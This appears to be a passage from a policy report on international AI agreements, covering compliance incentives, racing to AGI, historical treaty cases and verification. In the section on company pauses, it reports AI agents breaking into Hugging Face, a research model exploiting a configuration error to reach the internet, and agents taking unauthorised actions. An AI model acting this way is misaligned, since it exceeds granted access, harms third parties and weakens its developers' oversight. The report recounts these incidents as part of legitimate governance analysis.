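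If a secret, hurried AI project ends in disaster, the leader could lose everything and could not pass that loss on to the public. For the leader in the second row, if the chance of detection is 0.5, the expected penalty is 2 and the gain is 5, so cheating has an expected net gain of 3. If the leader values losing everything at 100, any chance of disaster above 3% makes cheating worse than complying. A leader who accepts Christiano's estimate of roughly 50% for an AI takeover under fast development would avoid such a project, while one who thinks a rival invented the danger would go ahead. Evidence about the risk could therefore restrain a leader whom inspectors cannot, if both sides trust that evidence.

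### Bargaining abroad and at home

To sign a treaty, most leaders need the agreement of both the foreign government and the people at home who could block it. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in 1988 as a two-level game. He called the range of deals that could win approval at home a country's "win-set". A treaty is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose two governments are discussing a pause in large training runs. The first country's legislature would approve a pause of up to six months. The second country's leadership wants at least four months and would accept up to twelve. The two countries could agree on any pause of four to six months. If AI companies then persuade the legislature to reject anything longer than three months, no deal is possible, even though both countries' leaders may want one.

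Companies can also widen the range of limits a government could accept, because their support makes a limit easier to defend to the public at home. OpenAI asked for shared safety standards in an essay of 30 November 2026 so that more cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

Concentrated power widens the win-set further, since the leader needs fewer people's consent. It also takes away a bargaining tool. A president can refuse a concession by saying the Senate would never ratify it, but a ruler whom nobody can overrule cannot credibly make a similar claim.

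Concentrated power makes an agreement easier to sign but less reliable. Putnam distinguished between leaders who break a promise deliberately and leaders who cannot get it approved at home. The second failure is more common when power is dispersed, but most negotiators would prefer it to the first because they usually learn of it before they have given anything up. A leader who can approve a deal alone can also abandon it alone, perhaps without telling anyone. Trump's personal assurance to Xi has this weakness.

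An assessor should therefore give little weight to how quickly or warmly a powerful leader signs, and more to whether the leader accepts something hard to undo, such as a domestic law that lets courts enforce the limit or inspectors who start work before any benefits arrive. A leader who planned to cheat would have reason to refuse those steps.

### When concentration helps

Fewer parties can make an agreement much easier to keep. If each party independently complies with probability 0.95, the chance that all comply is 0.95², or about 0.90, with two parties and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, with twenty. Two parties can also meet more often, and each has only one other to watch.

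The comparison assumes that concentration does not change how reliable each party is. If power inside each of the two countries became so concentrated that each complied with probability 0.60, the chance that both complied would fall to 0.36, no better than with twenty countries. Having fewer parties therefore still helps when each becomes considerably less reliable, but not when they have the kind of leader in the table's second row.

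The figure for twenty is also too pessimistic in some respects. A government that sees nineteen others complying has a better reason to comply itself. And while a single breach may leave nothing worth keeping in a two-party agreement, an agreement among twenty can survive cheating by eighteen of them for some time if those eighteen have too little compute to train a frontier model.

A dominant state can also pay for enforcement. Suppose inspections cost 30 units a year and prevent 100 units of harm. If twenty countries would each suffer 5 units of that harm, none has reason to pay for inspections alone, and each may wait for the others. A country that would suffer 40 units would still gain 10 after paying the full cost. A state with most of the world's compute could also deny violators its chips and cloud services, a heavier penalty than small countries could impose together. But the state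 that pays will probably decide whom to inspect, and someone else has to inspect it.

Secure rulers may even be better partners in one respect, because they have more reason to care about the long-term loss of cooperation. If that loss would be 4 units a year for ten years, a leader who will leave office in two years and cares only about those years counts 8 units, while a ruler who expects to stay for all ten counts 40. Mancur Olson similarly compared a secure dictator to a bandit who settles down and protects the people he robs because he wants to rob them again next year. A ruler has this reason to cooperate only while he still needs other countries, so it no longer applies once a decisive advantage is within reach.

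### The argument for racing to a lead

Some governments may prefer not to sign anything until they are ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains the reasoning for this and argues against it. A country races if it chooses its AI policy mainly to reach AGI before others do. It avoids restraining its own developers and tries to slow its competitors.

The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that earlier AGI would bring cures and economic growth sooner. They also argue that safety researchers need very capable systems to study and to use as assistants, so a slower pace would delay safety work too.

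On these assumptions, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score each outcome and revise the scores as their argument proceeds.

| Outcome for one country | As supporters of racing see it | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting the decisive advantage | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
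|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A race to build advanced AI creates dangers besides loss of control. A country that expects to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. If AI could locate nuclear submarines, or merely seemed able to, governments might doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike. Even perfectly obedient AI would solve neither problem, and a race leaves too little time for laws and diplomatic agreements. A race also undermines safety research. Much of that research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to use, which are of little value to a country that won't stop. If development runs twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

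A lead in AI may not give a project a decisive advantage. Being one step ahead may gain it very little, and it may need to be many steps ahead before it can dominate anyone. Rivals can prevent that by sabotaging the data centre or stealing the model, and AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing one. A country that rushes is also more likely to lose control of its own AI, which would leave it with no advantage.

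These replies are strong, but they don't fully refute the case for racing. After the third step, a country that expects its rival to hold back scores 3 whether it races or not, and a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival's restraint only at the last step, when the score for mutual restraint rises to 5 because the two countries can share safety research and check each other's compliance. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether cooperation can work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't assess how likely that is in their paper.

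If it can work, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does too. Under the final scores, a country does better to show restraint if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the scores means much, so the exact threshold is unreliable. But a country's choice still depends on its confidence in the other side, and its own behaviour can raise or lower the other side's confidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may create the rival it fears.

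They also claimed in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, citing modest government investment, researchers who moved between countries and the release of many open-weight models. That was reasonable then, but it is harder to defend after a year in which the US government tightened chip controls and the president said that whoever won superintelligence would win. Still, the pauses at American companies that year do not fit an all-out race.

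The scores describe what is good for a country, but a leader who would personally rule after a victory might again rank racing alone above mutual restraint. That would restore the prisoner's dilemma even if every argument about the national interest were correct. Concentration of power therefore weakens the best case against racing, which relies partly on leaders wanting what their countries need. The part of the case that still applies to these leaders is about the dangers they share with everyone else.

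A more moderate argument for getting ahead is that a country with a lead can use some of it to work on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a mutual slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

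The disagreement depends on how long safety work would take. If a year were enough, a lead of six to twelve months might nearly cover it, and an agreement with China would be useful but not essential. If it takes five years, no plausible lead would be long enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show how much of his objection is about rivals.

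Deterrence is another way to stop a rival. Under a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called mutual assured AI malfunction, states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first by covert means or cyberattack and, as a last resort, with missiles. In the compliance model, this penalty would arrive before the cheat became too strong to punish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might gain some time but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms would eventually reduce the need for large data centres, which others can find and hit. If projects also became very secure against hacking, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at the wrong building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remain undecided about deterrence. They are confident about cooperation, but concede that few people have proposed concrete ways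 to enforce an AI agreement beyond severe economic sanctions.

### What the companies' pauses show

Companies have already had to choose between speed and restraint without a treaty to bind them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge from its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The model predicts this fairly well, since the pledge would have disadvantaged Anthropic most in a close race and the only penalty for dropping it was criticism. Anthropic did at least change its rules in public, which is closer to withdrawing from a treaty than to cheating on one.

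OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some AI training after security incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some of its riskier training for several weeks after its agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed on 1 October and disclosed this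 three weeks later, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That is believable, since idle researchers and chips are expensive. But each of these pauses followed an accident, and both companies had traced the problem partly to their own training environments, according to Fortune. They had a fault to fix, and another break-in could have hurt them more than the delay. Pausing was sensible, but it doesn't tell us whether either company would keep a promise to a competitor when doing so was against its own interests.

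Anthropic's November delay is a harder test, because no incident forced it. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei stressed this point, and that Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

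In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Lifland's model suggests that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects the waiting period to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Since a pause can take up much of a company's lead and still have little effect on dangerous capabilities, treaty negotiators will need to assess a concession's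 effect as well as its length.

Outsiders also have little way to confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The engineer still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. This reasoning is sound and applies directly to agreements between states, because a claim is more credible when someone can punish the speaker for lying.

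The same post cites Amodei's October account of how Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. If so, the company began holding back the model in about the same month that it deleted its promise to pause. Written pledges can overstate or understate the restraint a company will show, so an assessor should look at its conduct as well.

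The 2026 pauses show that competition leaves some room for restraint, and that a few executives can stop a very expensive project within days. Those executives also decide when to restart it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would notice. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Governments would face the same uncertainty, which is the main reason two sides that both prefer restraint can still end up racing.

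The comparison with states fails in other respects. A company that misleads investors can end up in court, its staff can leave for a competitor, and its government can shut it down, but no court or police force has such authority over a great power. Anthropic lost some of its lead by pausing for six weeks, while a government may think that a delay that long puts the country's survival at risk. The evidence also comes from two companies in one country during a single year, and both were asking for regulation at the time and had reason to look responsible. Most importantly, no rival had promised to pause in return, so nobody has yet seen whether either company would keep its word after catching the other cheating, or after finding that it could cheat undetected.

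## How to use historical cases without stretching them

Nobody has yet tested an agreement on frontier AI, so people designing one borrow from agreements about atomic bombs, germs and industrial chemicals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it can show why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

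A bigger risk is that people cite only the part of a case that suits their argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on the precedents for each article, warns that a precedent shows a mechanism is feasible but does not guarantee that it will work. One safeguard is to ask the same questions about every case: who held the concentrated power, what they hid, who could check, what happened, and where the comparison to AI fails.

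### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government offered to give them up. The offer began with a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity agency. Its technical advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not control national atomic programmes, so they wanted a UN agency to own all the raw materials for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Countries could still run power stations under its licence. The agency would spread its plants around the world so that no country would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

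President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the offer, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the committee and changed its plan before announcing it on 14 June 1946.

Baruch's version would have begun with a survey of Soviet atomic resources, and the United States would have handed over its bombs only at a later stage. If the process had stopped after the survey, the Americans would have learned how much uranium the Soviet Union had and kept their bombs, while the Soviet Union would have gained nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of Soviet uranium and of Soviet scientific progress,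 and Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

The public quarrel was over a different veto, the one that lets each permanent member of the UN Security Council block the council's decisions. Baruch wanted to abolish this veto in atomic matters so that no country could use it to escape "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union was in a minority at the UN and would not give up its veto.

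Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would therefore have had to disarm before it could know whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

Critics of Baruch pointed out that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council agreed. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood their abstentions as a rejection. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

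Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a fairer order of steps would have saved the Baruch Plan, because several other obstacles could each have been enough to stop it. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. By the middle of 1946, American officials were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have exposed Soviet military secrets. The Baruch Plan is therefore poor evidence that a fair sequence would be enough to secure an agreement on AI, though one may still be necessary.

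Secrecy also distorted American thinking. One military plan from January 1946 assumed that the country had 196 atomic bombs when it had about seven, and a 1947 inventory visibly shocked Truman. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed during the war to cooperate on atomic development. Most policymakers, including Truman, did not know about the agreement, and Truman ignored it once he found out. A new president could easily do the same with Trump's personal assurance to Xi.

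Governments owned nearly everything in the atomic programmes of 1946, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that international organisations like the UN are often badly suited to direct participation by companies, and often oppose it. By 1946 everyone had also seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, and AI has had no comparable demonstration. Once a country can strike back after a nuclear attack, further bombs add little to its security, but nobody has found a similar point at which better AI stops being useful. More encouragingly, the American lead in AI is much closer to parity than the atomic monopoly was, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that military parity might have made a bargain easier in 1946.

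### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Countries began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to finalise the convention while preparing to violate it. Its leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a new programme around genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). They created Biopreparat, which appeared to do civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) says that it had 52 sites and that the whole system probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 or so in military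 facilities. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. Before 1985, the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles available to carry plague. These figures are approximate, because the official documents are still secret and most of the evidence comes from defectors and former staff.

The origins of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggest that setting a good example may not be enough. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and journalists watched the stocks being destroyed. Soviet officials visited the former American laboratories in 1972 but complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet security officers later told scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons. The United States had made this easier to believe. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes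 an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the country had a secret programme.

Fear of the United States was only part of the motive. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership, wanted money for a field in which his country had fallen badly behind. According to several former weapons scientists, he cared little about the weapons but knew the leadership would pay for them. A government that supports AI mainly for military reasons gives its researchers a similar incentive to exaggerate what a rival is doing.

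Outsiders had an early clue in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. Western governments had suspicions but no proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. The American and British governments needed three years to get an admission, according to CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Boris Yeltsin made the admission in January 1992, when he spoke of "a lag in implementing" the convention.

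By then the convention had been in force for almost 17 years. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that later that year Russia agreed to give visitors unlimited access to non-military biological sites and to discuss visits to military ones. The military laboratories remain closed to visitors. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. The US government claims that an offensive programme still exists, according to The Washington Times (2025).

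Biopreparat casts doubt on the compliance model's assumption that each insider has a 1% chance of reporting a breach. At that rate, its 50,000 employees would have produced about 500 informants, but Western governments had to wait for one senior defector in 1989 and another in 1992. The Soviet authorities divided the work so strictly that even managers did not know how the army meant to use the weapons, and employees could not easily leave the country. An assessor should therefore count only the people who understand what a project is for and can safely tell an outsider, who may be a tiny fraction of the staff.

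Davis writes that the programme's leaders also expected arms control to intrude further into countries' territory, so they worked on small, mobile production units that future inspectors would struggle to find.

Biological weapons closely resemble AI in one way, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same data centre can train a medical model or one for cyberattacks. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Training a frontier model takes far more electricity and specialised equipment than growing bacteria, so it should be harder to hide. But someone can copy a finished model in hours, and a project staffed mainly by obedient AI would have few people who might defect.

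The Biological Weapons Convention still has no body to assess compliance. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they would endanger trade secrets and defence research without catching cheats. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes such a body, with a process for countries to appeal its findings. Negotiators who plan to sign an AI agreement now and add verification later should know that countries have been trying to add it to this convention for decades.

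### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is an openly unequal bargain. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The five accept inspections only at civilian facilities that they choose to offer.

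Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Both then gained from keeping nuclear weapons out of other hands. But in 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb and saw Baruch's offer as a way to keep it behind the United States.

The inspections had a serious flaw, which was that inspectors mainly checked that declared nuclear material was still where it should be. Iraq, a member from the start, declared its research reactors and let inspectors visit them while it secretly tried to enrich uranium elsewhere, including in other buildings at the same nuclear complex. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to take highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors noticed it was missing.

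The programme came to light because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers than the treaty did, and an Iraqi defector helped them decide where to look. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A country that accepts it must declare much more of its nuclear industry, including research and uranium mines. Inspectors can also visit other buildings at short notice and collect dust to search for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but acceptance is voluntary, and countries with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

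Better detection has not always led to enforcement. In 1992 inspectors analysed North Korean samples and found that the country had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two suspect sites, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows any member to withdraw with three months' notice.

Even so, nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, because bombs are also expensive and countries such as Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead.

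The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrains countries that do not have nuclear weapons, while an AI safety agreement would have to restrain the countries leading in AI. If the United States and China exempted themselves, the agreement would not cover nearly all frontier AI projects. A simple nuclear bomb still needs roughly as much uranium as it did in 1970, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as algorithms improve. An AI agreement would therefore have to keep lowering its compute thresholds to restrict the same capabilities.

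### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont disputed the evidence and opposed regulation, but said in newspaper advertisements that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

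The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. When further regulation looked unlikely in the early 1980s, DuPont cut back its search for substitutes, and an industry group it had helped create lobbied against new limits. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The following year, the industry group and then DuPont announced support for international limits. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

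DuPont still would not stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping. Eleven days later an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining over much of the world as well as Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. In 1990 governments agreed on a full phase-out.

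Accounts differ on why DuPont changed its mind. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives much of the credit to science and diplomacy in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). He also reports that some Europeans suspected American companies of already having substitutes and wanting a treaty so they could sell them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a commercial advantage in international rules because they could create a market for more profitable substitutes. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson rejects the idea that the companies had a secret technical lead, because much of the work on substitutes came after they changed their position.

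Most of these accounts are consistent with DuPont fearing American regulation. Environmentalists had sued the government to make it act, so DuPont faced possible limits at home that would not apply to its foreign competitors, whereas an international treaty would bind them too. The company could also afford to give up CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue. DuPont probably had several motives, and the dates alone are not enough to separate them. It decided to stop making CFCs just after new evidence appeared in March 1988, but the treaty had already made a market for substitutes more likely.

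The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 it included a fund to help poorer countries switch. Each country reports its own production, but scientists can measure CFCs in the air independently, so they can detect secret production even if the producers falsify their records. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

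AI developers resemble DuPont in asking for rules that would also bind their competitors. But OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from AI and have no harmless substitute to sell. Google has more income from other businesses. Countries that gave up CFCs also did not have to fear that another country would gain a decisive advantage by cheating, and AI training cannot be detected by sampling the air, as CFC emissions can. The case therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that an industry can come to support limits when it expects regulation anyway and has something else to sell.

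### The East India Company

Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. Their company built forts and hired soldiers to protect its business. In 1757 its forces defeated the ruler of Bengal, one of the richest parts of India, after winning over one of his commanders. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring regions, home to at least 20 million people. By the early 1800s the company commanded about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

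Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the East India Company had acted like a government since the 17th century, when it already ran towns, held courts and fought wars. Popular accounts often describe it as a trading firm that suddenly became a government. If Stern is right, Parliament had more warning than those accounts suggest. The company's charter had allowed much of what it did, and each new power could look like a modest extension of the last.

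Parliament and even the company's directors had trouble finding out what was happening in India. A letter from London could take six months to reach Calcutta, and the reply took as long. Company officials there made private fortunes through trade and gifts from local rulers. A terrible famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, yet the company continued to collect taxes and pay high dividends. It was also running out of money and in 1772 had to ask the government for a loan.

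The request finally gave ministers a chance to impose conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general and a court in Calcutta, and banned officials from accepting gifts. The act worked badly, so in 1784 Parliament passed another that set up a Board of Control, through which ministers supervised the company's political and military decisions. The 1784 act also declared schemes of conquest contrary to the nation's wishes, but the company went on to conquer much more of India.

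The company's political leverage helps explain the delay. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and from 1767 the company paid the government £400,000 a year. Later, taxes on its tea supplied roughly a tenth of Britain's public revenue. The government could not easily punish a company whose profits it shared. The government had also come to want an empire, so some of what looks like a failure to control the company was agreement with what it was doing.

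Parliament did have one effective tool, because the company's privileges had to be renewed about every twenty years and each renewal was a chance to take some away. Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. The first serious law had come eight years after the company began to collect Bengal's taxes, but the Crown took over its territories only after 93 years, when a large part of the company's Indian army had rebelled in 1857. A licence for frontier AI that expired every few years would give a legislature similar opportunities, so it would not have to wait for a bankruptcy or a rebellion.

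When the East India Company lost its power, the Indians it had ruled came under the British government and gained no power themselves. A government takeover of an AI company could end the same way.

The East India Company operated thousands of miles from the state that had created it, whereas most American AI companies keep their headquarters and main data centres within reach of American police, so the government should be able to control them much faster. But AI develops far faster than an 18th-century army could expand, so an eight-year delay would be much more dangerous today. The East India Company also needed soldiers who could rebel, as many did in 1857, while a company with obedient AI might not need such people.

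### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who held the power | What they hid | Who could check | What happened | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The United States, as the only nuclear power | The size of its arsenal; Soviet progress on a bomb | Nobody, since the proposed agency never existed | No agreement, then an arms race | States owned the technology |
| Biopreparat | A few Soviet political and military leaders | A programme with tens of thousands of staff | Nobody with a right to inspect | Exposure by a defector after 14 years in force | Weapons work needed much less equipment |
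| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five nuclear states; inside Iraq, Saddam Hussein | Iraq's enrichment of uranium | The IAEA, at first mainly for declared material | Slower spread of weapons and, after 1991, stronger inspections | Leaders are largely exempt |
| Montreal Protocol | A few chemical companies | Some illegal production after the ban | Governments, and scientists who measured the air | Near-elimination of CFC production | Companies had substitutes to sell |
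| East India Company | A private company with an army | Officials' fortunes and weak finances | Directors and Parliament, months away by sea | Gradual state control over nearly a century | Distance from the home government |

Evidence outside the violator's control was usually decisive. It came from a defector in the Soviet case, from a defector and a lost war in Iraq, and from atmospheric measurements in the case of CFCs. Routine inspections seldom gave the first clear warning, although they did in North Korea. This is a reason to protect several independent sources of information, so that an agreement does not depend on the records a party chooses to provide.

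Rules also tended to become stronger after a shock, such as the discovery of the ozone hole, the exposure of Iraq's programme or the East India Company's financial collapse. But an outbreak, two defections and a presidential admission did not produce an inspection system for biological weapons. Negotiators might do better to agree in advance how to respond to a serious incident, while nobody knows whose it will be.

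The cases conflict on other points. Unequal terms helped defeat the Baruch Plan, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal and has lasted more than half a century. One explanation is that most countries on the weaker side of the treaty either did not badly want a bomb or had a powerful ally, while the Soviet Union in 1946 saw itself as a rival to the United States. China's position in AI is closer to that of the Soviet Union, so an openly unequal deal with it is unlikely to succeed.

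The cases are also mixed on whether a few powerful decision-makers are an obstacle. Stalin could rule out inspections on his own, and a small circle of Soviet leaders could approve a secret programme. But DuPont's executives could reverse the policy of the world's largest CFC producer within three weeks. The threat of regulation helped persuade DuPont, but the British government took decades to control the East India Company, whose money it needed. A government's dependence on a company may therefore predict the government's behaviour better than its legal powers do.

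Five cases cannot support a precise forecast, even where they agree. If five cases drawn at random from all comparable ones had the same result, the true rate of that result could still be as low as 55%, because at that rate all five would show it about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). These five are famous cases rather than a random sample, and a different selection could look more hopeful, such as one that included Intelsat, an organisation through which countries shared satellite communications. The five are also not independent, since the United States and the Soviet Union were central to three of them.

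Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early atomic negotiations as a single observation and recommend studying how decisions came about more than how the negotiations ended, which is good advice for the other cases too. A single case can still refute a claim that something never happens. Biopreparat shows that a programme with tens of thousands of staff can stay secret for years, and DuPont shows that a company can support a ban on its own product. Neither case establishes how often such things happen, so an analyst estimating a probability for AI has to rely mainly on present evidence about the companies and governments involved.

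## How to choose verification that a powerful party cannot disable

Iraq and the Soviet Union hid weapons programmes largely by controlling what outsiders could see. A government or company with frontier AI might do the same with its data centres. Anyone designing an agreement therefore needs to ask both what each verification method can detect and who could turn it off.

### What inspectors would have to establish

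An agreement might limit the size of training runs or the number of chips in one place, require certain safety tests, or restrict how a company deploys a finished system. Inspectors could check most of these limits by tracking chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), frontier developers need huge amounts of compute, and the equipment is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it is bulky. Tracking electricity would be less reliable because it has so many other uses.

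Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts, divide the job into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- Each declared training run or deployment happened as its operator describes it.
- The declared models, data and code meet the rules, for example by passing a required safety test.
- The known data centres are not doing large undeclared jobs as well.
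- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the work of one.

If all four claims are true, every large use of AI chips complies with the agreement. A cheat needs to defeat the checks on only one claim and will choose the one with the weakest checks. If inspectors would catch a false statement about the first three with probability 0.9 but would find a hidden data centre with probability only 0.2, the whole system would catch a cheat with probability of about 0.2, and raising the 0.9 to 0.99 would not change that.

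"Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Baker and colleagues don't claim their methods would catch much smaller uses. They also doubt that any agreement could hold back a given ability forever, since chips and algorithms keep improving. They think verification would mainly give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

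### Counting chips and their working hours

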